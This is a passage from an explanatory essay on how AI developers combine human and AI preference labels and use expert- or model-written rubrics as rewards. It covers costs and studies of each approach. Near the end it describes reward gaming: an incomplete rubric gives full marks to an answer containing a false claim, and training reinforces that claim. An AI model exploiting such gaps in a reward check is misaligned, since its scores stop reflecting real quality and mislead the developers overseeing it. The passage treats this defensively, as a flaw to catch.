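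The comparison with random selection is fairer, because both methods used the same altered labels. Human labels on suspect pairs raised the win rate for conversations by 8.9 points over AI labels alone, while human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised it by 3.3 points. At Lee's prices, labeling 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000 with people, $6,000 with AI, and $10,690 with AI labeling every pair and people also labeling 7% of them. The mixed system would cost somewhat more than this, because the difficult pairs would take people longer than average.

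Some pairs are difficult because there is no right answer. In the Skywork project, even trained annotators often couldn't confidently say which of two ambiguous answers was better. One more person's choice between such answers may be little better than random. It makes more sense to send people disputes they can settle, such as whether Webb took the first picture. Pairs where the choice is only a matter of taste can either be left out or given to several people.

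Having people review only disputed cases also misses the judge's confident mistakes. If GPT-4o had learned the false claim about Webb and applied it consistently, the reward model would learn to match its labels, and the pair would never reach a person. Xu and colleagues had people check a sample of the safest-looking pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the data, which would be fewer than 100 pairs out of 100,000. If 2% of the safe-looking labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no mistakes about 13% of the time. A sample of 300 would reduce this to about 0.2%.

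*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) also sends selected comparisons to people and the rest to AI, but it measures how well the resulting labels represent people with different preferences. This measurement would matter if an AI judge predicted most users' preferences well but regularly got those of parents of young children wrong. A developer who looked only at average accuracy might not notice, and would have little reason to spend the budget for human feedback on parents.

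People and models can also divide the work on a single answer, with annotators marking faulty passages and the model rewriting them. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could mark the passages too, but they hadn't tried it. The rewriting cost almost nothing compared with the annotators' time, which suggests that a developer should automate the rewriting first, and the marking only after testing a model on that task.

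### What people are hired to write now

Leading developers still use both people and machines, but Lambert notes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6, released in 2026. For the later GPT-6 Astra, it lists both synthetic data and human-generated text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor and includes grading during reinforcement learning among the improvements. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers.

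Early post-training relied heavily on complete answers written by people. According to Lambert, apart from collecting preferences, developers now use people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Many also hire experts to write rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A judge model can then check the criteria one at a time. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to use reinforcement learning where no program can verify the answer. Katya, the writer who worked through Mercor, did something close to writing a rubric when she listed what made her answers ideal.

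The reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the telescope question might give a weight of 5 to "every claim about a first is true", 3 to "a nine-year-old can follow it" and 2 to "all the findings involve Webb". Bard's answer might meet only the last two and score 0.5.

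Rubrics save experts time because a model can use them to grade many answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on 321 prompts and held out another 81. The prompts had an average of 7.44 expert-checked criteria each. A Gemini model graded about 12,800 answers during training for roughly $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer. The average score on the held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This result is probably a little too favorable, because the researchers also used those prompts to pick the best version of the model. Scores on the training prompts fell back in the last two passes through the data, so more grading didn't keep improving the model.

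A rubric that takes an attorney half an hour to write at $400 an hour costs $200, about as much as the attorney's correction in the earlier example. The correction supplies one good answer, and it becomes less useful in a preference pair as the model changes. The rubric can be used to grade any number of answers, including those of later models. But it doesn't give the model an example of a good answer, so it helps only if the model sometimes produces one.

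Models can also write rubrics. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question in medicine and science, because human-written rubrics were scarce. The models worked from reference answers, so the rubrics still drew on people's knowledge. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of human ones but missed finer detail, including criteria based on clinical knowledge. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions brought its wording closer to that of human rubrics, but not necessarily its meaning.

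A missing criterion can be worse than a vague one. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a rubric that checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer with another factual error got full reward. Without the criterion about firsts, Bard's telescope answer would score 1.0 instead of 0.5, and training would reinforce the false claim. Before using a rubric, a developer can pay a second expert to write the worst answer that still gets full marks, then add a criterion that catches it.
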